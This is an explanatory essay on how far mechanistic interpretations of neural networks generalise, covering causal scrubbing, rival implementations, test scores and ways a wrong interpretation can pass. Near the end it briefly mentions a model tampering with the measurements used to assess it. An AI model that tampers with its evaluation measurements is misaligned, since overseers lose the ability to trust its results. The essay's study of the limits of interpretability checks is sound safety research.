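# How far an interpretation of a neural network can be trusted beyond the inputs it was tested on

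## Why agreement on a test set leaves many mechanisms possible

A neural network is a computer program that engineers train instead of writing line by line. They choose its layout, usually a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on the output of the layer before. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, the network's parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The trained network is called a model. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute on the way to the output, depend on the input. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every parameter and activation, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

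*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level details, which are fully known but opaque. An interpretation is a stated hypothesis about such an algorithm, specifying which parts of a model compute what and how they produce a behaviour. For example, a researcher might propose that some components of a language model identify the country in a question and that others retrieve its capital. A component can be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces the behaviour. The implementation is whatever the model actually computes on every input it can receive, including untested ones.

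Researchers commonly check a circuit by ablation, replacing a component's activation to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over the data, or its value on another input from the data (resampling ablation). If the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, that supports the circuit. Faithfulness usually means how closely an interpretation matches what the model computes, and it is only meaningful relative to a stated test. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that papers have regularly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

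All these checks run on a particular set of inputs, the evaluation set, drawn from a distribution, which is a source that produces some kinds of input often and others rarely or never. Inputs of a kind that the source never or almost never produces are out-of-distribution. Distribution shift occurs when a model in use meets inputs from a different source than the one its testers drew on. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A fish detector and a finger detector would give the same answers on photographs of anglers holding their catch, but different answers on photographs of an aquarium. The same review says that someone understands a network when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". No evaluation set covers every possible input, so predictions about the rest need support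 beyond agreement on the set.

### One function, several algorithms

Sorting is a mild example of this problem. Quicksort and mergesort both turn the list 5, 2, 8, 1 into 1, 2, 5, 8, but they take different steps. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, say the 5, puts the smaller elements on one side and the larger on the other, and repeats this within each side. Mergesort splits the list into single elements and merges them back together in order, first 5 with 2 and 8 with 1, then the two resulting pairs. With 5 as the pivot, quicksort makes four comparisons and never compares 8 with 1. Mergesort makes five, including that one.

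Two computations are extensionally equivalent on a domain if they give the same output for every input in that domain. They differ intensionally if they reach their outputs by different steps, whether or not the outputs agree. The terms come from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains that we can think of a function either as a set of input-output pairs or as a rule for getting from input to output. For example, adding one gives the same pairs as adding two and then subtracting one, but the rules are different. Rules matter in practice because, as a lecture note from the Chennai Mathematical Institute points out, all sorting algorithms define the same function, yet a programmer wants to tell the efficient ones from the inefficient ones.

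Two programs can be extensionally equivalent on one domain but not on a wider one. Quicksort and mergesort produce the same output for every list of numbers. But if they sort customer orders by price and two orders have the same price, their outputs may differ, because most versions of mergesort keep tied items in their original sequence, while common versions of quicksort can reverse them.

A trained network may also have learned a different algorithm from the one a person would think of first. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. A person might do it with ordinary carrying, but the model used a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

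### The reciprocal example

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post by Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), contains a small example in which a difference in steps alone becomes a difference in answers. They built small computational graphs by hand, so that they knew exactly how each one worked, and used them to examine causal scrubbing. This test makes every activation swap that would be harmless if an interpretation were correct, and measures the effect on the behaviour.

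One of the graphs takes two digits from 1 to 9, *x*0 and *x*1, computes their reciprocals, and returns True if 1/*x*0 < 1/*x*1. The interpretation under test is that the graph computes whether *x*0 > *x*1. Since both numbers are positive, multiplying both sides of 1/*x*0 < 1/*x*1 by *x*0·*x*1 gives *x*1 < *x*0. The graph and the interpretation therefore give the same answer on all 81 possible pairs.

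*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports an average error of 0 both for a hypothesis that spells out the reciprocals and for one that leaves them out, so both pass the test. Randomly shuffled labels give an error of 0.49, which is about what chance predicts. The answer is True for 36 of the 81 pairs, so two independent draws from the labels disagree with probability 2 × (36/81) × (45/81), or 0.494. The simpler hypothesis makes no errors anywhere on this domain, so its score of 0 is not an accident of sampling.

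The post considers only positive digits, but the inputs could also be negative. If both numbers are negative, their product is still positive and the argument above still holds. If exactly one is negative, the product is negative, so the multiplication reverses the inequality and the graph returns the opposite of what the interpretation predicts.

| *x*0 | *x*1 | 1/*x*0 | 1/*x*1 | Graph: 1/*x*0 < 1/*x*1 | Interpretation: *x*0 > *x*1 |
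|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | True | True |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | False | False |
| −2 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.25 | True | True |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | True | False |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | False | True |

There are 324 ordered pairs of whole numbers from −9 to 9, excluding zero, which has no reciprocal. The signs differ in 162 of them, so an interpretation with a perfect score on the evaluation set is wrong on half of this larger domain, even though the graph is the same and the test contained no mistake. This artificial example shows that a perfect score is compatible with situations like those the post describes, but the post expressly makes no claim about how often trained networks get into them.

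### Counting what a test leaves open

How many different functions can pass the same test? For yes-or-no functions of a fixed number of bits there is an exact answer. With *n* bits there are 2^*n* possible inputs. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of them independently, so there are 2^(2^*n*) such functions. Suppose a tester has checked *m* distinct inputs. The outputs on those are settled, the other 2^*n* − *m* are free, and the number of functions that agree on everything tested is

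2^(2^*n* − *m*).

A function that maps ten bits to one bit has 1,024 possible inputs. If a tester checks 1,000 of them, almost 98 per cent, the output on each of the other 24 could still be 0 or 1, so 2^24 = 16,777,216 functions fit the test results. These include one that is right on every input and one that is wrong on all 24 untested inputs. Each further input tested halves the number of candidates, so testing every input would identify the function, but this is feasible only for small systems.

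These are counts of functions, meaning input-output behaviours. The number of implementations is even larger, because many programs can compute the same function. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, produce the same sorted list by different steps.

Training does not pick from this set at random, so the set's size alone may be a poor reason for pessimism. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this using functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that chose uniformly among these functions did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks of the usual kind did much better when the target function was simple.

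Mingard and colleagues' explanation is a bias towards simple functions that exists before training starts. They measured how often a network with random parameters expresses a given function *f*, and found that the probability falls exponentially with the function's complexity *K*(*f*), roughly as 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*) at most, where *a* and *b* are constants. They estimated complexity by how far one can compress the list of the function's outputs. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but in the published version of 2025 they claim that the bias exactly counteracts that growth in numbers.

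So the 16,777,216 functions are far from equally likely, and someone who knows that the intended function is simple has some reason to think the network learned it, though how much is less clear. Across 1,000 random starting points, the networks in the seven-bit experiments still converged on many different functions, and for a standard amount of bias the most common result was typically simpler than the target. A bias towards simplicity also helps little when two simple rules both fit the data.

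### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) constructed such a case. The model reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and answers True or False. Here *o*(*j*) is the number of opening parentheses among the first *j* symbols, *c*(*j*) is the number of closing ones, and *n* is the length of the string. The case involves two rules.

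- Equal-Count answers True if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), so that the whole string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- Nested answers True if, in addition, *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*, so that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

Of the four strings of length two, "()" is True under both rules, and "((" and "))" are False under both. The fourth, ")(", is True under Equal-Count because it has one parenthesis of each kind, but False under Nested because the closing parenthesis comes before the opening one.

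Any string that satisfies Nested also satisfies Equal-Count, so the strings fall into three groups. *Patterning* (2026), a later paper that reuses the task, labels them nested, equal-count and neither. The rules disagree only on the equal-count group, whose strings have equal counts but do not nest properly. Of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, 184,756 have equal counts and only 16,796 of those nest properly, so the rules disagree on 167,960 strings, or 16 per cent. A tester who drew strings uniformly at random would draw one of these almost at once.

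Li and colleagues deliberately kept strings with equal counts but bad nesting out of the training and validation sets. In both sets, half the strings are nested and half have neither property, so a model can score perfectly using either the Equal-Count rule or the Nested rule. They trained 270 transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on a million strings, and all reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the validation set. The ambiguity showed up in practice on the out-of-distribution test of 1,000 reserved strings, where one cluster of models answered True nearly every time, as Equal-Count requires, and another mostly answered False, as Nested does.

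This task shows that coverage depends only partly on the number of inputs tested. In the ten-bit calculation, few inputs are untested and the rival rules are arbitrary. Here, two sensible rules both fit a million examples, and both would still fit a million more from the same source.

### What evidence about internals can rule out

Outputs on the evaluation set alone cannot distinguish between implementations that agree there. A model's activations may help distinguish them, since implementations with identical outputs may have different activations. This is the reason to interpret a model rather than only test it.

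A researcher who can test the reciprocal graph only on the digits 1 to 9, but can read its intermediate values, can still learn something about how it handles negative numbers. On the input (4, 2), the graph computes 0.25 and 0.5 before it produces its answer. On (5, 2), it computes 0.2 and 0.5. A few such readings suggest that the graph takes reciprocals, and the researcher can then use algebra to predict that it will go wrong when the inputs have different signs. This prediction assumes that the graph still takes reciprocals when the inputs are negative, which is a reasonable guess for a graph with two operations but less obviously so for a model with billions of parameters.

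The parentheses task works the same way. The strings ")))(" and "()))" each have one opening parenthesis and three closing ones, so both rules answer False. A mechanism that only tallies totals ends with the same tally for each string. A mechanism that checks nesting must be sensitive to order, and the closing parentheses first outnumber the opening ones at the first symbol of ")))(" but at the third symbol of "()))". Activations could therefore distinguish the rules on strings where their answers are the same.

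Fewer mechanisms remain possible, but there is still more than one. For example, a program might compare *x*0 with *x*1 correctly but have an extra branch that returns True whenever *x*0 is −7. The evaluation set contains only the digits 1 to 9, so the branch's activations are zero on every input. A resampling ablation would replace zero with zero and correctly show that the branch doesn't matter on that data. A researcher who also read the program's parameters could in principle find the branch, and would find it in a program this small. A large network has far more parameters to read, and the relevant ones aren't labeled.

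### The most malicious compatible implementation

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argues that "an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it." Its reasoning is that extensional equivalence is relative to a domain, here the test set, so implementations that behave identically on the test set may behave very differently on other inputs.

The maxim can be put more exactly. Let *I* be an interpretation and *D* the data used to test it. Call an implementation compatible if it would pass the same tests of *I* on *D*, and let *C*(*I*, *D*) be the set of all compatible implementations. Let *X* be the inputs that matter, meaning those on which someone intends to rely on the model, and let *h*(*c*, *x*) measure how bad the behaviour of implementation *c* is on input *x*. What the tested interpretation guarantees is then that things will be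 no worse than

max *h*(*c*, *x*), taken over all *c* in *C*(*I*, *D*) and all *x* in *X*.

In the reciprocal example, *D* is the 81 pairs of positive digits. Suppose *X* is the 324 pairs of non-zero whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the user wants to know which number in a pair is larger. The reciprocal graph belongs to *C*(*I*, *D*) and is wrong on 162 pairs. If the tests check only outputs, *C*(*I*, *D*) also contains a worse program, which is right on the 81 tested pairs and wrong on the other 243. The level of assurance depends on that program, even though the graph that Scheurer and his colleagues built does better.

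"Malicious" here describes a worst case. It does not imply that the model has intentions or that anybody tampered with it. Computer scientists similarly speak of an adversary who picks the worst input for an algorithm, without supposing that such a person exists. The simplicity bias that Mingard and his colleagues measured is one reason to ask whether the worst case is a sensible standard for a model produced by ordinary training.

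For a real model nobody can list the members of *C*(*I*, *D*), so the expression cannot be computed, but it does show what would help. Adding data to *D* while keeping the old tests can remove members of the set but never add any. A smaller *X* also helps. If a user will only ever enter positive digits, the reciprocal graph's behavior on −1 does not affect them.

The remaining way to reduce the number of rivals is to change the interpretation itself. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends making it more specific, because a claim about every neuron has few or no intensionally different rivals, while a claim such as "this part sorts a list" is equally true of quicksort, mergesort and every other sorting method. The post calls this point trivial in theory but easy to miss in practice when there seems to be one obvious algorithm for the job. More specific interpretations are also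 harder to read. People want interpretations because a model has too many parts to follow one by one, and a hypothesis that mentions every part is about as hard to read as the model. Any interpretation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and the rivals in *C*(*I*, *D*) can differ from one another in whatever it omits.

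## Stating the claim and testing it by swapping activations

An interpretation such as "these components identify the country" does not specify which experiments would count against it, and researchers have generally decided that case by case. In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed deriving the tests from the interpretation itself, which someone must first write in a strict form. Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks code against a statement of what it should do.

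### Writing the interpretation down

The form starts from the evaluation set *D* and a function *f* that assigns a number to each item in it. Usually *f* runs the model on the item and returns the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. The interpretation has to explain the average of *f* over *D*, such as why a model has a low average loss on a certain kind of text. The choice of *D* is therefore part of the claim. For example, an explanation of how a model predicts repeated names in web pages doesn't cover computer code.

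The interpretation itself, written *h* = (*G*, *I*, *c*), has three parts.

- *G* is a graph of the model's computation, including the loss. Each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one node to the next. *G* has to give the same value as *f* on every input, but researchers may redraw it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms.
- *I* is a smaller graph that a person can read. Its nodes compute features of the input, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
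- *c* is the correspondence, which matches each node of *I* with its own node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an arrow between two nodes, *G* must have an arrow between their counterparts.

Any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is, according to the interpretation, unimportant for the behaviour.

The correspondence does not specify how a feature shows up in an activation. A node of *I* only sorts inputs into classes, and two inputs are in the same class if the node has the same value on both. The test uses only these classes, which is why the reciprocal graph passed under both descriptions in Scheurer and his colleagues' experiment. No two digits from 1 to 9 have the same reciprocal, so a node that holds *x*0 and a node that holds 1/*x*0 sort the inputs into the same classes.

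Redwood Research illustrates the form with a model that reads three numbers, *x*1, *x*2 and *x*3. Each item in the dataset also has a label, True or False. Nodes A, B and C feed node D (unrelated to the dataset *D*), which produces the answer. According to the interpretation, A checks whether *x*1 > 3, B checks whether *x*2 > 3, D takes the OR of the two checks (True if at least one is True), and C and *x*3 don't affect the answer. If the interpretation is correct, the model will get an item wrong whenever the OR disagrees with the item's label.

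### Which swaps should be harmless

If this account is right, a tester can make two kinds of swap without changing the answer. One is a swap within a class. In both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), *x*1 is greater than 3, so A's activation on one item should work equally well on the other. The same is true of node D, because the OR is True for both items, but not of B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

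The other kind, a free swap, applies to anything the interpretation treats as unimportant. C's activation can come from any item in the dataset. The values of *x*2 and *x*3 that reach A can too, because A is supposed to depend only on *x*1.

Causal scrubbing makes both sorts of swap at once, and as many as the interpretation permits. To keep the swaps separate, it treats the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It then works backwards from the output. For an example run, suppose the numbers are digits from 0 to 9 and the label is always the correct OR.

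1. Draw a reference item at random, say (5, 6, 7, True), and keep its label.
2. For node D, draw an item with the same OR as the reference item, say (8, 0, 4, True).
3. For A, draw an item that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether *x*1 > 3, say (9, 5, 1, True). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether *x*2 > 3, say (2, 3, 8, False). For C, draw anything.
4. Keep the 9 as A's *x*1, but take its *x*2 and *x*3 from a random item, say (3, 7, 2, True), so that A runs on (9, 7, 2). Keep the 3 as B's *x*2 and take the rest from another random item, so that B runs on, say, (6, 3, 0).
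5. Feed the resulting activations of A, B and C into node D, and measure the loss of its answer against the label from step 1.

A outputs True and B outputs False, so node D outputs True, which matches the label. By this stage the run uses only the reference item's label. Steps 2 to 4 apply the same rule recursively. At each node, the procedure chooses a replacement item, which then becomes the reference for the nodes further back.

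In step 4, A receives *x*2 and *x*3 from the same random item, which affects what the test means. Drawing them from different items would also be reasonable, but it would test a slightly more specific claim because it would break any connection between the two numbers. The published procedure uses one random item for all the unimportant inputs to a given node and separate items for different nodes. Someone who states an interpretation informally has probably never considered this choice, but has to make it when writing the interpretation in this form.

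An appendix to the post *Causal scrubbing* proves that, under the swaps, each node of *I* receives the same combinations of inputs, equally often, as when the whole graph runs on one item at a time. Subject to that condition, the procedure chooses items as randomly as possible, so it preserves only the relationships in the data that the interpretation specifies.

### The score

Averaging the result over many runs gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed(*h*, *D*). If the interpretation is accurate, the swaps should do no damage, so

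E_scrubbed(*h*, *D*) ≈ the average of *f*(*d*) over all *d* in *D*.

The raw difference between the two sides is hard to read, since a gap of 0.3 may be large for one task and small for another. The team therefore converts it into a percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_model).

*L*_model is the loss of the untouched model, and *L*_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. *L*_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the items, which corresponds to the claim that outputs are unrelated to inputs. An interpretation that fully preserves the behaviour scores 100 per cent, and one that does no better than shuffling scores 0. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 100. According to the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, it means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing interpretations.

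### A parentheses checker

The team first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. "Balanced" means the same as "nested" in Li and colleagues' task. The researchers had already analyzed this model with other methods and thought they knew how it worked. In their account, the model checks the two conditions of the Nested rule separately, and three attention heads pass the results to the output.

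They divided the account into three claims and tested them in combination. The heads are numbered by layer, then by position within the layer.

| Claims tested | What they specify | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis; head 2.1 checks the nesting | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | Also, where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information: the overall proportion of opening parentheses, from head 0.0, and the first symbol | 88% |
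| 1 and 3 | Also, how head 2.1 does its check: position by position, reading from right to left | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All of the above | 72% |

Redwood Research calls the claims reasonably but not completely accurate, and takes the losses as a sign that the account misses some paths or misidentifies some features.

The percentages make the claims look more accurate than the losses do. The untouched model has a loss of 0.0003 and the shuffled one a loss of 4.30. When all three claims are tested together, the loss is 1.22, so the share recovered is (4.30 − 1.22)/4.30, or about 72 per cent. But about 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of only 0.57 and would recover 87 per cent by the same formula.

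This comparison is a little unfair to the interpretation because the model is extremely confident, so each error adds a lot to the loss. With shuffling, the model is wrong on about 39 per cent of strings and has a loss of 4.30, or about 11 per error. An interpretation that leads to a few confident mistakes will have a higher loss than a cautious guess, even if it carries more information. Measured by accuracy, the model with all three sets of swaps is right on 82 per cent of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74 per cent. The shuffled baseline was chosen to help explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including its confidence, but it would be badly misleading to read "72 per cent recovered" as "72 per cent understood".

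### Induction heads

The second test concerned a behaviour called induction in a language model with two layers of attention heads. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalska" and later "Marta" again, the model can predict "Kowalska" by looking back at what followed "Marta" the first time. Interpretability researchers had a simple explanation. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which word came just before. An induction head in the second layer then looks for a position whose preceding word matches the current one, and copies the word there.

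An attention head has three inputs: a query (what to look for), keys (what each position offers for matching) and values (what to copy). In the simple explanation, the query and values come directly from the words, and only the keys come from the first layer. In a test on web text where induction was likely to help, this explanation recovered only 35 per cent. Tested separately, the claim about queries recovered 51 per cent, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about values 90 per cent. Checking the claims one at a time would therefore have made the explanation look more accurate than making all the swaps together.

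The team then revised the interpretation to let the head match on three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one. The revised version also lets the query and the values draw on the first layer's processing of the current position, and it treats three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word as special cases. This version recovered 86 per cent.

These percentages are not comparable with those for parentheses, because 0 per cent is defined differently. For induction, it is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text and the rest of the model runs normally. That loss was 0.213, against 0.160 for the untouched model, so the whole scale spans 0.053. The researchers also used the score to decide what to revise in their interpretation, so the 86 per cent partly measures how well they fitted it to their data. The low score for the simple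 explanation is stronger evidence, because nobody had adjusted that explanation to the test.

### Why a more specific interpretation scores lower and rules out more

In both studies the score fell when the interpretation became more specific. Each added claim permits more swaps, often several layers deep, and any of them can lower the score if the claim is slightly inaccurate. When all three claims about parentheses are tested together, a single run can combine activations from up to 51 different strings, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. That head classifies a string as unbalanced if the check fails at any position. If swapped activations made the check fail wrongly at only 1 per cent of positions, independently of one another, the head would still misclassify a balanced string of 40 symbols about a third of the time (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33).

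The extra swaps also rule out rival implementations. Suppose that in the three-number model, A instead checks whether *x*1 > 3 and *x*2 ≤ 3, while B still checks whether *x*2 > 3. Node D's output stays the same on every input, because B outputs True when *x*2 > 3, and A outputs what it did before when *x*2 ≤ 3.

A coarse interpretation states only that node D computes the OR, so it allows swaps between whole items with the same OR, and the altered model passes this test perfectly. The finer interpretation also allows changes to the *x*2 that reaches A, and these expose the difference. In the run described earlier, A receives (9, 7, 2). The altered A answers False because 7 is greater than 3, B also answers False, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the digits are uniformly random, this happens in 14.4 per cent of runs, because the item drawn for node D has *x*1 > 3 and *x*2 ≤ 3 with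 probability 0.24, and the *x*2 that reaches A is then greater than 3 with probability 0.6.

If a second interpretation permits every swap that the first does, and more, then any implementation that keeps its behaviour under all the second's swaps also keeps it under all the first's. Moving from the first interpretation to the second can therefore shrink the set of compatible implementations *C*(*I*, *D*) but cannot enlarge it. An interpretation that puts every input in its own class permits no swaps between inputs, so it recovers 100 per cent and rules out nothing. A score is thus informative only if we know how specific the interpretation was.

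Even the finer test does not rule out some rival explanations. If A and B simply pass on *x*1 and *x*2, and node D checks whether the larger is greater than 3, every permitted swap leaves the answer unchanged, although neither A nor B compares anything with 3. Redwood Research acknowledges that matching classes is a weaker claim than one might want to test, and that it does not rule out all incorrect interpretations.

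The argument about shrinking sets also assumes that passing requires a perfect score. In practice the team accepted scores below 100 per cent, which it describes as inconsistent with how strict the method is about which swaps it permits. Any tolerance allows implementations that deviate on a small share of the data, and those may be the ones that matter to someone worried about rare failures.

In the induction study, the researchers accepted lower recovery in exchange for a more specific interpretation. An intermediate version recovered 91 per cent, but it left several first-layer heads untouched and made no claim about what they did. The team preferred the version that recovered 86 per cent because it made a definite claim about those heads and included swaps to test it.

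### Limits that the authors state

Causal scrubbing can only build its swaps from the data supplied. If no other item in *D* shares the relevant property with the reference item, the item can only be replaced with itself, and that part of the claim goes untested. In an example from its authors, probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. Features that vary continuously cause the same problem, because two inputs seldom have exactly the same value and the method does not allow swaps between values that are only approximately equal. The authors suggest generating items with the required property instead of searching for them. They also tried allowing approximate swaps, but this raised conceptual problems that they had not resolved.

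Because of this limit, the test cannot rule out an implementation that differs from the interpretation only where the data provides no swaps. In the three-number model, A might instead check whether *x*1 is between 4 and 9. On a dataset of digits, every swap would match the interpretation's prediction, but the model would fail on the number 12. A tester can at least find out how much of the claim went untested by counting the items in each class, since a class with one member adds nothing to the test.

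Two features that always occur together in *D* produce the same classes, so the method cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. For example, on the training strings of Li and colleagues, a node labelled "equal counts" and a node labelled "nested" would permit identical swaps, so both implementations stay in *C*(*I*, *D*).

Even an imperfect correlation can cause trouble. In an early version of the parentheses study, heads 1.0 and 2.0 were interpreted as checking only for equal counts, and this interpretation recovered 88 per cent. Adding the condition that the string starts with an opening parenthesis raised this to 93 per cent, but the researchers observed that they could not have known from the 88 per cent alone that anything was missing. Redwood Research describes this as a common way for an interpretation to be partially correct, and says its seriousness depends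 on the kind of reliability someone needs.

The paper also warns that an incomplete interpretation can pass the test. A model may use a rule of thumb that works on some inputs, along with other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule applies, the suppressing components only reduce performance. If *D* contains mostly such inputs, an interpretation that omits those components makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide the omission of something else that contributes to performance. The test then doesn't rule out models with components that do almost nothing useful on *D* but take over on other inputs.

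The *Causal scrubbing* appendix constructs an interpretation that is plainly false but still gets an excellent score. The model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns 0 in either mode. The model's best policy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if both modes are equally common.

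The false interpretation is that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. Given a hard item whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing looks for other items on which the model would output 1 if this interpretation were true. Half are hard items, where the model actually outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy items on which it happens to guess 1, and that output earns 10 points when swapped into the hard item. The average for hard items rises from 0 to 5, and the overall average from 0.25 to about 2.6. The scores rise because the interpretation uses the correct answer to select items, so the swaps add information the model didn't have. A tester who requires the score to match the original would notice an increase this large, but it is harder to notice when a decrease elsewhere cancels it out.

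### Explanations that later arguments can overturn

*Causal scrubbing* argues that these failures do not count against its method in particular. It treats explanations of neural networks as defeasible, meaning that a further argument can undermine a good one, whereas a valid mathematical proof rules out any later proof of the opposite. The guess in its appendix is that no efficient procedure could check explanations and reject every false one. The problem is probably NP-hard, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

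They therefore propose testing the interpretation against an adversary, who may add details to it. Each added detail forbids some of the swaps that the original permitted. If forbidding them changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. In the hash example, the adversary could add that the model behaves differently in the two modes. This would forbid swaps between easy and hard items, and the false interpretation would lose its advantage.

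The proposal requires a way to combine the adversary's version with the original, but the researchers say they do not know how to do that when the two describe the model with graphs of incompatible shapes. Such mismatches can easily arise, because any redrawing of *G* that gives the same outputs is legitimate. In an earlier draft of the same work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

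The reply is a reasonable account of how evidence about networks accumulates, but it limits what a good score can support. If an explanation is accepted only until someone produces a better argument, confidence in it should depend on how hard people have looked for one, which the score doesn't measure.

### Causal abstraction, and what became of the method

Atticus Geiger and his colleagues had developed a similar test from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Their test also transplants activations from one input to another, but it includes swaps that should change the answer. For example, the OR is False on the input (1, 2, 4). If the interpretation is right, giving A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4) should change the answer to True, and the tester checks whether it does. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two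 inputs are in different classes for A. It makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, and it never compares the model's output with the output of *I*.

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared these two tests with a third, called locally consistent abstractions. They found that each test accepts some interpretations that another rejects, so a report that an interpretation passed is incomplete unless it names the test.

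Causal scrubbing has not become a standard check. Buck Shlegeris, one of its co-authors, later reviewed the post and still thought its measure of how much an interpretation explains was by far the most reasonable one available. He considered its main contribution to be negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He suspected that others had not adopted the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believed they were. It can also be slow, because it recomputes a node once for every path from that node to the output.

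A reply to the review lists several uses of such tests on very small models. In one, an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. In another, researchers used the tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or that anyone would. He recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some further task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it.

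## Two ways a wrong interpretation can pass

Most of the rival implementations so far matched the interpretation on the evaluation set and differed from it elsewhere. But an interpretation can also pass a test while being wrong about the evaluation set itself. This can happen when the test averages over inputs, because improvements on some can hide damage on others. The tester's intervention may also put the model into an internal state that no input produces, where it gives the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses.

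### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and his colleagues, who built the reciprocal graph, demonstrated the averaging problem with two more hand-made graphs. In one, the input is two bits and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The model returns the first bit. The interpretation is that the model returns the second, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

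| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both error columns average 0.5, because the swaps harm two inputs and help the other two by the same amount. Scheurer and his colleagues count this as 100 per cent of the loss recovered. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0 here, because the model does no better than chance and shuffling its outputs also produces a loss of 0.5.

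The other example doesn't have this problem. The input is three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four numbers. The model outputs this sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. According to the interpretation, the last number doesn't matter, so a tester may replace it at random.

The input 4, 9, 6, 1 sums to 20, but the model answers 22, an error of 2. Swapping −1 into the last place changes the answer to 20 and removes the error. For 4, 9, 6, −1, which sums to 18, the opposite swap gives 22 and an error of 4. Half of all swaps put back the same number and leave the error at 2. The average error is therefore ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as without swaps. Shuffled labels give an error of 6.0, so the interpretation gets a genuine score of 100 per cent even though it ignores one of the four numbers.

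The cancellation depends on the model already being wrong. If it summed correctly, its loss would be 0 and the same swaps would raise it to 1, because answers that are 2 too high and 2 too low both count as errors. With an offset of 1, the loss would rise from 1 to 1.5. The improvements fully make up for the damage only when the offset is 2 or more. Scheurer and his colleagues therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task. The cancellation also depends on the choice of loss. If the tester squared the errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and the test would reveal the mistake.

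These failures were constructed, and the same researchers found that the test often works. They took a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tried all 24 interpretations of the order. Swapping the first two digits doesn't change any intermediate sum, and it left the loss unchanged. The loss was higher for interpretations with more of the order wrong.

### Averages and adversaries

To remedy this, Scheurer and his colleagues recommend looking at individual items. The average absolute change in error from a swap is 1 in the offset example and 0.5 in the XOR example. Either figure would reveal the problem, although opposing effects could in principle still cancel within a single item.

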